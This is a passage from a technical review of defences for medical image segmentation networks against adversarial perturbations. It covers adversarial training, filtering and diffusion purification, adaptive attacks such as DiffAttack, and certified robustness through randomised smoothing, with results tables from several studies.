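| UNETR | Random noise | 73.2 | 61.4 | 61.8 | 30.0 |
| UNETR | VAFT without consistency loss | 74.7 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| UNETR | Full VAFT | 75.7 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 66.3 |
| UNETR++ | None | 84.7 | 77.5 | 73.1 | 45.3 |
| UNETR++ | PGD | 75.4 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 38.2 |
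| UNETR++ | FGSM | 81.1 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 37.5 |
| UNETR++ | BIM | 74.8 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 35.7 |
| UNETR++ | Random noise | 80.1 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 41.4 |
| UNETR++ | VAFT without consistency loss | 81.9 | 69.1 | 65.4 | 76.5 |
| UNETR++ | Full VAFT | 82.7 | 70.6 | 67.0 | 78.2 |

According to the paper's supplement, the voxel attacks on the defended networks used a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, and VAFA used a cap of 20. The undefended rows above use the same settings but come from a separate table. That table also lists PGD with a budget of 8, which left UNETR++ at 67.1. This figure is not directly comparable with the defended networks' results, which were measured with a smaller budget.

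At the correct budget, PGD training made UNETR++ worse in every column. Its score fell by 9.3 points on clean scans and by 9.7 points under PGD, the attack the training was meant to resist. None of the six defended versions matched the undefended UNETR++ under PGD.

A trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness cannot explain a network that got worse at both, so something else probably went wrong. The undefended networks were already trained by their developers, and Hanif's group lists no control that it trained on unaltered scans with its own procedure. The closest to a control is the network trained on random noise. Noise hardly affects UNETR++ at test time, yet training on it lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points. Perhaps half of the 9.3-point loss therefore came from the training procedure.

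PGD and BIM are nearly the same attack, but UNETR's clean scores after training on each were 1.6 points apart, with one score 0.8 above the undefended network's and the other 0.8 below. Differences of this size may therefore be due to chance. The 1.4-point gain from full VAFT is similar in size, so it does not establish that frequency training improves clean accuracy. The consistency loss had a more regular effect, raising the clean score of both networks on BTCV and on the ACDC cardiac scans by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

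### The break-even share of attacked scans

Whether a defence raises the average score depends on how often attacks happen. Let c be the Dice points that a defence loses on clean scans, g the points it gains on attacked ones and q the share of scans that are under attack. The defence comes out ahead when q · g is greater than (1 − q) · c, which means that q has to exceed

c / (c + g).

The table applies this to Hanif's results, using unrounded scores where the paper gives them:

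| Network and defence | Attack | c | g | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNETR, PGD training | PGD | 0.8 | 2.9 | 23% |
| UNETR, PGD training | VAFA | 0.8 | 10.3 | 8% |
| UNETR, full VAFT | PGD | −1.4 | 3.2 | Ahead at any share |
| UNETR++, PGD training | PGD | 9.3 | −9.7 | None |
| UNETR++, PGD training | VAFA | 9.3 | −7.1 | None |
| UNETR++, full VAFT | PGD | 2.1 | −6.9 | None |
| UNETR++, full VAFT | VAFA | 2.1 | 32.9 | 6% |

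For UNETR++ with PGD training, g is negative, so no share of attacked scans would justify the defence. Mistakenly using the undefended score at a budget of 8 would give g = 0.7 and a break-even share of 93%, which is high but still too favourable to the defence.

Even in the best result for UNETR++, the gain on attacked scans outweighs the loss on unaltered ones only if at least 6% of all scans are attacked. If one scan in a thousand were attacked, a defence that gained 32.9 points on that scan would lower the average score if it lost more than 0.03 points on each of the others. Image filters may come closer to that limit than adversarial training does. Dietrich and McShannon measured a loss of 0.3 points on unaltered scans with theirs.

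A clinic might not weight every Dice point equally, as the formula does. A loss of two points on every scan may go unnoticed, while a fall from 85 to 45 makes a mask useless. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid such large falls could reasonably accept a defence even when the share of scans attacked is well below the break-even share. But g also depends on the attack, and a stronger attack could shrink it towards zero.

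### ROG and nnU-Net on clean scans

On the official test scans of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, which are unaltered, ROG averaged a Dice score of 0.69 and nnU-Net averaged 0.75. Daza and colleagues submitted a single small network, while nnU-Net combines the predictions of several, so the difference can't be attributed to ROG's adversarial training. Network size also seems to matter. C2FNAS, which uses one fixed model for most tasks, also averaged 0.75, but it has 6.5 times as many parameters as ROG and needs almost five times as much computation.

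The paper also does not specify whether the submitted ROG was adversarially trained. Daza's group compared ROG with and without this training on its own validation data and found no major drop in performance on clean scans in most tasks.

### Small tumours

ROG's deficit varies widely between tasks. If the published scores follow the Decathlon's usual task order, ROG scored 0.36 on lung tumours against nnU-Net's 0.69, which accounts for more than two-fifths of the total gap, while the two were level on the hippocampus and pancreas tasks. ROG's design may contribute to this variation. Daza and colleagues found that shorter versions of its lattice suited small objects and longer ones suited large objects, and they chose a compromise.

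There is little direct evidence on how adversarial training affects the segmentation of small tumours in clean scans. BTCV has no tumour labels, and a large loss in one organ could look small in its averages. If Hanif's averages cover 13 organs and the background, the 2.1-point drop for UNETR++ after full VAFT could in principle come entirely from a 29-point drop in a single organ.

The closest evidence concerns lung nodules. Lu and colleagues report that an ordinary U-Net scored 86.7 on clean images and an adversarially trained one scored 83.7 under an l2 attack. The trained network presumably scored at least as well on clean images as it did under attack, so adversarial training lowered the clean score by at most about three points. But each image was tightly cropped around a nodule, so the test measured how well the network outlined a nodule that was certain to be there. The tumour argument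 is that a robust network would miss faint tumours altogether, which this test did not measure.

### Scans from other hospitals

Adversarial training might be worth some loss of accuracy on unaltered scans if it helped networks cope with unfamiliar scanners. *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Intensity Attack for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) reports the most encouraging result. Its method, AdverIN, trains networks on adversarial changes in image intensity. The study trained networks on data from every source but one and tested them on the source left out. On prostate MRI from one unseen source, AdverIN raised the Dice score from 61.2 to 74.8. The paper highlights this source, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Results on unseen retinal photographs also improved.

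*Adversarial Consistency for Single Domain Generalization in Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) covers a harder case, in which the network learns from only one source. In one test, the network trained on abdominal CT and segmented MRI. The full method beat a version without adversarial training, which averaged 84.3. Removing a mutual information term instead lowered the score slightly more, so adversarial training accounts for only part of the method's success.

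Both methods generate changes meant to resemble a new scanner or protocol, so their success does not show that a network trained to resist PGD would also do better at a new hospital. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) combined PGD with ordinary augmentation. They report better results both under attack and on shifted data, with high clean accuracy. However, they studied classification and simulated the shifts by changing the contrast of existing images. A direct test for segmentation would compare an existing pair of networks, such as ROG with and without Free training, on unaltered scans from a hospital that supplied no training data.

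## Purifying or filtering the image before segmentation

Input purification processes the scan before it reaches the segmentation network and leaves the network unchanged, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product it cannot retrain. Its main weakness is the evidence for it, because researchers have mostly tested purifiers on perturbations computed for the network alone. In image classification, attacks computed for the purifier and network together have removed much of the apparent protection.

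### Blurring, rescaling and averaging

Dietrich and McShannon tried three simple defences on the thyroid ultrasound images that they had attacked with added speckle or with altered middle frequencies:

- Denoising blurs the image with a Gaussian filter (standard deviation 1 pixel) and then replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood.
- Random preprocessing makes five copies of the image, rescales each by up to 10%, blurs each by a random amount and averages the network's five probability maps.
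- The stochastic ensemble also makes five copies, with random shifts, rescaling, blur, brightness changes and faint noise. A majority vote gives a provisional mask, and the final average gives more weight to predictions that agree with it.

HD95 is in pixels:

| Defence | Clean Dice | Clean HD95 | Speckle attack, Dice | Speckle attack, HD95 | Frequency attack, Dice | Frequency attack, HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
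| None | 0.760 | 32.9 | 0.47 | 47.6 | 0.65 | 40.9 |
| Denoising | 0.757 | 40.8 | 0.57 | 49.6 | 0.67 | 48.5 |
| Random preprocessing | 0.758 | 37.1 | 0.55 | 48.3 | 0.67 | 43.7 |
| Stochastic ensemble | 0.761 | 37.3 | 0.55 | 49.1 | 0.66 | 43.3 |

Denoising recovered 36% of the Dice score lost to the speckle attack, and the other two defences recovered 28% to 29%. All three gains were statistically significant, but their confidence intervals overlap too much to rank the defences reliably. No defence achieved a significant gain against the frequency attack, but with only 31 images the study could not rule out a useful effect. This attack lowered the Dice score by only 0.11, and the 95% interval for random preprocessing runs from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.07.

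The filters barely lowered Dice on unaltered images. However, denoising worsened HD95, which rose by eight pixels on unaltered images and also rose under both attacks. The network also drew larger nodules after denoising. On unaltered images, precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76 and recall rose from 0.76 to 0.81, which implies outlines roughly 14% larger in area. The changes in precision and recall nearly cancel in the Dice score.

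Under the frequency attack, denoising lowered precision by 0.04 and raised recall by 0.07, so it probably enlarged the masks again without undoing much of the attack. Under the speckle attack, it raised recall by 0.14 and precision by 0.03. Larger masks alone would have lowered precision, so denoising undid at least part of that attack.

Denoising lowers the Dice score by 0.003 on a clean image and raises it by 0.10 on an image with added speckle. By the break-even formula for defences, it therefore improves the average Dice score only if more than about 3% of images are attacked this way. Measured by HD95, denoising makes segmentation worse whatever share of images is attacked.

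### Why the filters recover so little

The noise in the speckle attack was already too smooth for this filter. The attack smooths its noise with a Gaussian of 1.5 pixels before adding it, and the defence then blurs the image with a Gaussian of 1 pixel. A second blur reduces the root-mean-square size of such noise by a factor of about

√(1.5² / (1.5² + 1²)) = 0.83,

so about 83% of the noise remains before the median filter runs. This calculation ignores the variation in the image's own brightness, but it explains why most of the damage survived. A wider blur would remove more of the noise and also more of the nodule's edge.

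The frequency attack moves the crests of the waves that make up the image. A Gaussian blur lowers the waves' amplitude but leaves the crests where they are, so it doesn't undo the attack. At 38 cycles per image, a frequency that the attack's band always included, the blur keeps about 65% of the amplitude, so the wrong texture is fainter but still present.

### Compression, detection and purified training data

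Purifiers designed for medical segmentation date from 2020 and work on the frequency content of the image. One compresses every image, with the rounding tuned to remove perturbations while barely degrading the masks of unaltered images. Another uses a detector to find suspicious images and a reformer to repair them.

Filtering only the scans that a detector flags spares most unaltered scans. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of them, the filter would do about a twentieth as much harm to unaltered scans on average, provided the flagged scans were typical. But an attacker can take the detector into account and search for a perturbation that ruins the mask without being flagged. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting attacks on classifiers.

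Compression is also a poor defence against VAFA, the attack of Hanif and colleagues, because VAFA works by rounding frequency coefficients. Once the attack has rounded a coefficient to zero, rounding it again cannot restore the missing detail. Attackers can also use VAFA's smooth approximation of rounding to get a usable gradient through compression defences.

Purification can protect training data as well as new scans. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared network without exchanging their scans, and an attacker who alters one hospital's scans can damage the network for all of them. Kim and Yoo (2025), in *Data Poisoning Attack Defense and Evolutionary Domain Adaptation*, purify altered cardiac MRI scans in k-space, the frequency representation in which MRI scanners collect their data:

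1. An encoder splits the features of the scan into two sets, one for rebuilding the image and one for segmenting it. A training penalty keeps the two sets as uncorrelated as possible.
2. A decoder rebuilds the image from the reconstruction features alone, which changed little when Kim and Yoo attacked the scans with FGSM. The segmentation features shifted markedly.
3. The software repeats the process three times, and the hospital trains on the result.

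A central server uses each hospital's training loss to decide which hospitals need this treatment, because the loss falls more slowly and oscillates more when the scans contain perturbations. For PGD perturbations on one of the two datasets, the server detected 96% of the attacked hospitals, and 99% of its detections were correct.

In the main experiments, the attacker controlled two of the eight simulated hospitals. The shared network reached a Dice score of 82.9 with purification and 75.4 without it. Some of this gain may come from having more data, because the server leaves a flagged hospital's contribution out of the shared network. The attacks targeted only segmentation, and an attacker who knew the design could try to disturb the reconstruction features too.

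### Wavelet filtering inside the network

Lu and colleagues built a filter into the network itself. Their method, LNG-SWR, uses the Haar wavelet transform, which splits an image into four bands. For each block of 2 × 2 pixels, with intensities a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the bands are:

- LL = (a + b + c + d)/2, the overall brightness of the block
- LH = (a − b + c − d)/2, the difference between left and right, which responds to vertical edges
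- HL = (a + b − c − d)/2, the difference between top and bottom, which responds to horizontal edges
- HH = (a − b − c + d)/2, the diagonal detail

The filter keeps LL unchanged and sets HH to zero. It multiplies LH and HL by learned weights between 0 and 1, so that the network can keep edges useful for segmentation. The inverse transform rebuilds an image from the bands. The network adds features from this filtered copy to features from the original.

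LNG-SWR has two other parts. The first adds a small amount of random noise to the features inside the network during training only, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for lung nodules and liver tumours and 0.1 for thyroid nodules. The second is a module at the coarsest level of the U-Net that uses long, thin filters to gather context along rows and columns.

Lu and colleagues compared LNG-SWR with an ordinary U-Net on three datasets. The table gives Dice scores. SSAH is the high-frequency attack, and a dash marks a score that the paper does not list:

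| Images | Network | Clean | PGD, l-infinity | PGD, l2 | SSAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules (CT) | U-Net | 86.7 | 37.6 | 76.9 | 35.3 |
| Lung nodules (CT) | LNG-SWR | 87.3 | 69.5 | 82.2 | 71.8 |
| Lung nodules (CT) | U-Net, adversarially trained | – | 76.3 | 83.7 | – |
| Lung nodules (CT) | LNG-SWR, adversarially trained | – | 87.1 | 87.2 | – |
| Thyroid nodules (ultrasound) | U-Net | 83.0 | 37.6 | 63.5 | – |
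| Thyroid nodules (ultrasound) | LNG-SWR | 89.1 | 65.4 | 86.4 | – |
| Liver tumours (MRI) | U-Net | 76.4 | 21.8 | 64.1 | – |
| Liver tumours (MRI) | LNG-SWR | 78.2 | 48.8 | 74.2 | – |

LNG-SWR's gains under attack are large, but its wavelet filter accounts for little of them. On thyroid nodules, Lu and colleagues added the parts one at a time and attacked each version. Under the l-infinity attack, the context module raised the score by 9.6 points, the training noise by 12.6 and the wavelet filter by 2.6. Adding the parts in a different order might change how much each contributes. Still, the result suggests that LNG-SWR's robustness comes mainly from the training noise and the context module, and much less from removing perturbations from the image.

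Adversarial training alone also protected the lung network better than LNG-SWR did (76.3 against 69.5 under the l-infinity attack). Combining the two gave 87.1, which is 0.2 points below the clean score of LNG-SWR without adversarial training. The attack lowers an ordinary U-Net's score by 49 points but barely lowers this network's. The network may really be that stable, or PGD may have failed to find the damaging perturbations. The obvious next tests would be a longer attack and a gradient-free search, both at a stated budget.

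Their experiments are stricter in one respect than those on the ultrasound filters. The wavelet transform is an ordinary layer with usable gradients, so PGD computed on the whole network automatically includes the filter.

### Can a high-frequency filter stop a low-frequency attack?

An attacker can still use low frequencies when a filter removes only the high ones. A perturbation that changes all four pixels of every 2 × 2 block by the same amount lies entirely in the LL band, so the wavelet filter passes it on unchanged, even if it uses the full l-infinity budget. A perturbation with random signs spreads its energy evenly over the four bands, so deleting HH removes only a quarter of it, and that quarter can still reach the network through the unfiltered image.

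Gaussian blur also leaves coarse patterns mostly intact. At the width Dietrich and McShannon used, it keeps about 93% of the amplitude of a wave 16 pixels long but almost erases a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel.

VAFA degrades 3D networks mainly through low frequencies, and Lu and colleagues did not test it or any other low-frequency attack. SSAH targets the high frequencies that their filter suppresses, and PGD can alter any frequency but is not designed to favour low ones. The training noise might give some protection against VAFA, but the wavelet filter probably would not. *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) introduces an attack on 3D scans that manipulates low, middle and high frequency bands, which could be used to test this directly once someone extends LNG-SWR to volumes.

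### Diffusion purification

Filters remove certain frequencies whether they belong to the perturbation or to the anatomy. A generative model can instead base the removal on what it has learned about normal images. The leading models for this are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the standard method, DiffPure. It works as follows:

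1. Shrink the attacked image x slightly and add Gaussian noise z, so that x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z. The closer α is to 1, the less noise there is.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one.
3. Pass the cleaned image to the original network.

The added noise is meant to drown the perturbation, so that the diffusion model restores the image without it. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images come closer together as the noise increases. They also proved a limit on how far the purified image x̂ can lie from the clean one. With high probability,

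‖x̂ − x_clean‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂ · γ,

where δ is the perturbation, C₁ and C₂ are constants and γ grows with the noise level. The last two terms are the price of purification. More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys more of the image, so the developer has to find a level in between.

One attraction of DiffPure is that nobody has to choose an attack to train against. Nie and colleagues compared it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using three attacks. The third shifts pixels sideways instead of changing their brightness. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly:

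| Defence | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1.0 | Shifted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on l-infinity attacks | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training on shifted pixels | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

Tests of diffusion purification on organ or tumour segmentation are hard to find, and the well-known evaluations all use classifiers. Classification is an easier test because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after the diffusion model moves the edge of its ear by three pixels, whereas the same shift at the edge of a small tumour changes the mask.

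DiffPure is also too slow for real-time use, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge. Some versions take 100 denoising steps, so a scan divided into 100 overlapping cubes would need 10,000 passes through a 3D diffusion model before segmentation could start.

### How much noise a small lesion can survive

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used noise with a standard deviation of 17% of the intensity range, assuming standard settings for diffusion models. On a CT window from −100 to 300 HU, that would be about 68 HU. If a liver tumour is 10 HU darker than the tissue around it, as before, and covers 1,000 voxels, the noise in its average brightness is 68/√1000, or about 2 HU, and the tumour remains detectable. If it covers 50 voxels, the noise is nearly 10 HU, about as large as the contrast. The diffusion model then has to rely more on its training data, and if those scans contained mostly healthy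 liver, it will tend to fill in healthy liver.

Less noise would preserve the small tumour but might leave the perturbation in place. No noise level works against some attacks. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is enough to brighten this tumour to match the liver, and any noise level high enough to hide that change also hides the tumour's contrast. Even a perfect diffusion model would tend to leave the change in place, because the result looks like a normal liver. Diffusion purification can remove perturbations that look unnatural, but it offers little protection against those that look like healthy tissue.

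Two papers from 2025 try to reduce the damage that purification does to the image. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* argues on theoretical grounds that earlier methods disrupt image content too much. In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues argue that adding the same amount of noise everywhere harms pixels that needed no repair. They vary the noise across the image, guided by an analysis of how the network uses the image. This approach needs particular care in medical scans, where the regions that matter most to the network may include the lesion.

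*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the best number of diffusion steps is still hard to find. It also describes existing purifiers as weak against unrestricted attacks, which do not keep each pixel's change within a small limit. VAFA and the speckle attack both exceed or ignore that limit, so results from standard PGD tests may not apply to these attacks.

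### Computing an attack through the purifier

For a purifier P and a network f, an adaptive attack looks for the perturbation that maximises

J(f(P(x + δ)), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where J is the network's loss and y the correct answer. The difficulty depends on P. A Gaussian blur has an exact gradient that costs almost nothing to compute. For random rescaling, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For compression, the attacker can run the real filter forwards and use a smooth substitute for it when computing gradients, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

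Diffusion models are much harder to attack this way. They run a deep network for hundreds of denoising steps, which together form a chain of thousands of layers. Gradients can vanish or explode along this chain, storing it takes too much memory, and the random noise changes the result every time. In their own tests, Nie and colleagues solved the memory problem by recomputing the chain backwards, and they averaged the gradient over 20 random draws.

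Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, then built a stronger attack. It has three main elements:

- A second loss term measures the distance between the noisy image at a given step on the way up and the partly cleaned image at the same step on the way down. Raising this distance at many steps pushes the diffusion model towards a wrong reconstruction, without waiting for a gradient from the classifier at the far end.
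- The attack stores only the intermediate images and rebuilds one segment of the chain at a time, so memory use hardly grows with the number of steps.
- The attack keeps working on images that the classifier already gets wrong, because with a random defence one wrong answer may be luck.

The table shows how much the measured robustness of one defence depends on the attack. The defence is DiffPure with a standard CIFAR-10 classifier and a budget of 8/255, and the figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

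| Attack | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0 |
| SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries | 83.4 |
| Square Attack, a random search | 82.8 |
| BPDA | 78.1 |
| AutoAttack with gradients through the diffusion model | 70.6 |
| DiffAttack | 46.9 |

DiffPure's accuracy of 70.6% was higher than the roughly 65% that the best comparable adversarially trained classifier kept under AutoAttack, but the 46.9% it kept under DiffAttack was far lower. DiffAttack also lowered the accuracy of a diffusion defence on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, from 40.9% to 28.1% at a budget of 4/255. Every accuracy that Kang and colleagues list for DiffAttack is a multiple of 1/128, so they probably tested at most 128 images in each experiment. That would give a standard error of about four points, which is too small to explain DiffPure's fall of 24 points.

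The two gradient-free attacks, Square Attack and SPSA, did not reveal this weakness, since both left the accuracy above 80%. Good results against random-search attacks are therefore weak evidence that a purifier works, including in medical networks.

Randomness may explain part of the earlier overestimate. When Nie and colleagues ran DiffPure without fresh noise during the denoising steps, accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8%, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They took this as evidence that randomness makes a defence more robust. However, randomness can also make a defence harder to test. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the randomness has raised concerns about gradient masking and cites an experimental evaluation that found the robustness gains overestimated.

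DiffPure kept just over half of its clean accuracy under DiffAttack, so it offers some protection. Nie and colleagues also found that purifying images before passing them to an adversarially trained classifier gave better results than adversarial training alone. However, they measured this with AutoAttack, and the gain might be smaller under DiffAttack.

### What an attacker can be expected to know

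Dietrich and McShannon argue that it is realistic to test a filter against an attacker who has not prepared for it, because a hospital may add the filter after the developer has trained the network, and the attacker may never learn of it. Their argument holds for some threats. Malware that adds a perturbation prepared months earlier would not adapt to a new filter, so a secret or frequently changed filter might stop it.

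The argument is weaker for the attacks that Dietrich and McShannon ran. Both attacks search by querying the network. If a hospital installs a filter in front of the network, every query passes through it, so the search adapts to the filter even if the attacker doesn't know it exists. In their experiments, the attacker queried the unprotected network, and the defences processed only the finished images. That order would require the hospital to install the filter after the attacker's search but before the attack itself. Dietrich and McShannon acknowledge that adaptive attacks could be more effective.

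They also suggest using the disagreement among the ensemble's five predictions to flag doubtful masks for a human reader. This could help even when the filter fails to repair the mask. But an attacker who can query the whole system can search for perturbations that make all five copies produce the same wrong mask.

Testing the filters against an adaptive attacker would take little compute. With the original limit of 500 queries for each of the 31 images, the denoising filter would need 15,500 passes through a small 2D network, and the other two defences would each need five times as many.

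## Guarantees that a mask cannot change

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change a pixel's label, however the attacker computes the perturbation. It gives a lower limit on a network's robustness, whereas attacks can give only an upper limit. On medical images, the sizes proven so far are much smaller than those usually allowed in attacks.

### Voting over noisy copies

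Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for classifiers in 2019, is the method that has scaled best to large networks. The software adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, segments the noisy copy, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. Each pixel then gets the label it received most often. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, known as the "smoothed" network, and not to the original network.

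Suppose that a pixel receives one label with a probability above τ, where τ is at least one half. Then its majority label stays the same under every perturbation δ with

‖δ‖₂ ≤ R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A standard normal variable falls below 0.674 three-quarters of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.674. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the certified radius is therefore about 0.17.

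The noisy copies of a scan form a cloud around it, and a perturbation of length r moves the whole cloud by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The network labels any given noisy copy the same way whichever cloud it came from, so a small perturbation can change the vote only slightly. In the worst case, all the copies that get the wrong label lie beyond a flat boundary, and the perturbation moves the cloud directly towards it. The share of copies with the right label then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r equals the certified radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of half that radius can lower the share to no less than 63%.

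The argument holds for any network architecture and weights. The developer can enlarge the radius by adding more noise or raising τ, but more noise hides more of the image and a higher τ disqualifies more pixels.

### How SegCertify handles many pixels

A mask has hundreds of thousands of labels, so one unstable pixel can invalidate a certificate that has to cover them all. Even if each pixel's test has only a small chance of error, some of the tests will almost certainly be wrong. With an error rate of 0.001 per pixel, a 512 × 512 image could contain about 262 false certificates.

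Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, solved both problems with a procedure called SegCertify:

1. Segment a few noisy copies, typically 10, and note each pixel's most common label as a guess.
2. Segment 100 fresh noisy copies and count how often each pixel receives the guessed label. Reusing the first copies would bias the count.
3. For each pixel, compute the probability of a count at least this high if the label's true probability were only τ. This is the pixel's p-value.
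4. Sort the p-values and compare the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on, where N is the number of pixels and α the permitted error for the whole image. Stop at the first failure.
5. Return the guessed label for every pixel that passed, abstain on the rest, and report the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

Step 4, the Holm correction, keeps the chance of even one false certificate in the image below α, usually 0.001. For a 512 × 512 image and τ = 0.75, the first pixels pass only if at least 97 of the 100 copies agree, although the theorem needs a probability of just over 75%. Once about four-fifths of the pixels have passed, 96 copies are enough. Using more copies would therefore remove many abstentions.

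Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, with a network trained on noisy images. Training with noise had lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 97% to 91% of pixels. At σ = 0.25, SegCertify certified the correct label for 88% of pixels and abstained on 11%. At σ = 0.5, it certified the correct label for only 34%. Each photograph took 93 seconds, compared with half a second for ordinary segmentation.

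### How small the certified radius is

The radius is an l2 length, so it limits the perturbation of the whole image. Most attacks on medical scans have an l-infinity budget instead, so their l2 length grows with the size of the scan. The table compares the two, with intensities from 0 to 1:

| Perturbation | l2 length | Multiple of the 0.17 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 at every voxel of a 96 × 96 × 96 cube | 29.5 | 175 |
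| 8/255 at every pixel of a 512 × 512 X-ray | 16.1 | 95 |
| Speckle attack on thyroid ultrasound (Dietrich and McShannon) | 5.9 | 35 |
| Targeted attack on skin images (Ozbulak and colleagues) | 3.9 | 23 |
| Certified radius at σ = 1.0, τ = 0.75 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Certified radius at σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 | 0.17 | 1 |

Even the targeted attack, which was designed to keep the l2 length low, produces a perturbation far longer than the largest radius in the table. A perturbation of length 0.17 changes each voxel by about 0.05/255 if it is spread evenly over the cube, which is 0.07 HU on a CT window of 400 HU. If it is concentrated in one place, it changes only 28 voxels by 8/255.

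More noise cannot close this gap, because certifying a length of 29.5 with τ = 0.75 would take noise with a standard deviation 44 times the full intensity range. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites earlier work that describes this as a curse of dimensionality. It also notes a gap between certified accuracy and the robustness that adversarial training achieves in tests. These tests may overstate robustness, as tests with weak attacks often have, but that alone cannot explain a gap of two orders of magnitude in perturbation size.

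### What the guarantee covers

Within the radius, the guarantee holds against white-box, adaptive and targeted attacks, and against frequency attacks such as VAFA. It also helps a hospital that doesn't know whether someone has altered a scan it received. If the software certifies a label on that scan, any original within the radius has the same majority label.

A certified label may still be wrong, because the proof concerns only the label's stability. If a network consistently mistakes a cyst for a tumour, that mistake can be certified. The guarantee does not cover pixels on which the software abstains. The certificates also depend on random sampling, and with α = 0.001, up to one image in a thousand may contain a false certificate.

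An attacker could still make a certified pixel blank, though not give it a different label. Fischer and colleagues state their theorem for the version of the network that abstains, but they prove only that the majority label stays the same. At the edge of the radius, that label's probability may have dropped from τ to just over one half, and the software would then abstain. A mask full of blanks would at least be noticeable in a clinic.

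Changes of scanner or protocol usually far exceed the certified radius. Fischer and colleagues note that smoothing can also certify parametrised changes such as rotations, if the software samples random rotations instead of pixel noise, and they did this for 3D models of objects. Nothing comparable exists for a change of CT reconstruction software, because a few parameters that could be sampled don't describe such a change.

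### Certified masks for X-rays, skin lesions and polyps

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) applied smoothing to medical images in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, which they describe as the first study to do so. They used five public 2D datasets: three of chest X-rays (JSRT with 247 images, Montgomery with 138 and Shenzhen with 662), one of 2,694 skin lesion photographs and one of 612 colonoscopy images of polyps. They used a fifth of each dataset for testing, and certified three segmentation networks with 100 noisy copies per image, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001.

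Their main change to SegCertify was to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model before segmenting it. This step, called denoised smoothing, works as follows:

1. Add noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the point in the diffusion model's schedule with the same ratio of noise to image. If the model keeps a share α_t of the image's variance at step t, this is the step where (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ².
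3. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t, so that it looks like the model's usual input at that step.
4. Let the model predict the clean image in a single call, and segment the result.

The proof treats the denoiser and segmentation network as one network. Because it holds for any network, it also covers attacks computed through the denoiser. The segmentation network needs no retraining on noisy images, and the denoiser, a public model trained on photographs, needed no medical training. Diffusion purification also denoises images, but its protection is uncertified and better attacks have weakened it.

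The table gives Dice scores on JSRT for ResUNet++, the most robust of the three networks:

| Noise σ | Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Pixels abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, uncertified | – | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |

The lungs and heart survive noise as large as the image's whole intensity range, but most of the clavicles are lost. Plain SegCertify, with a network trained on noise of σ = 0.25, did slightly better than the denoiser at that noise level (0.83 for the clavicles). At σ = 1.0 it failed, scoring 0.07 for the lungs and 0.02 for the heart. Training on noise also lowered the network's score for the lungs in unaltered images from 0.97 to 0.91.

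On skin lesions, the denoiser version had certified Dice scores of 0.85, 0.83 and 0.77 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.79, 0.41 and 0 for plain SegCertify. But the benefit depends on the segmentation network. On the Shenzhen X-rays, DeepLabV2's certified Dice score for the lungs fell from 0.80 at the lowest noise level to 0.04 at the highest, although the other two networks stayed near 0.9. Laousy and colleagues overlook this failure when they describe the results as good on all three networks.

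Denoising in many small steps worked less well than denoising in one step. Repeated steps rely more on the model's ability to generate plausible detail, and Laousy and colleagues warn that this can create artefacts. A U-Net denoiser trained on the X-rays did worse than the model trained on photographs.

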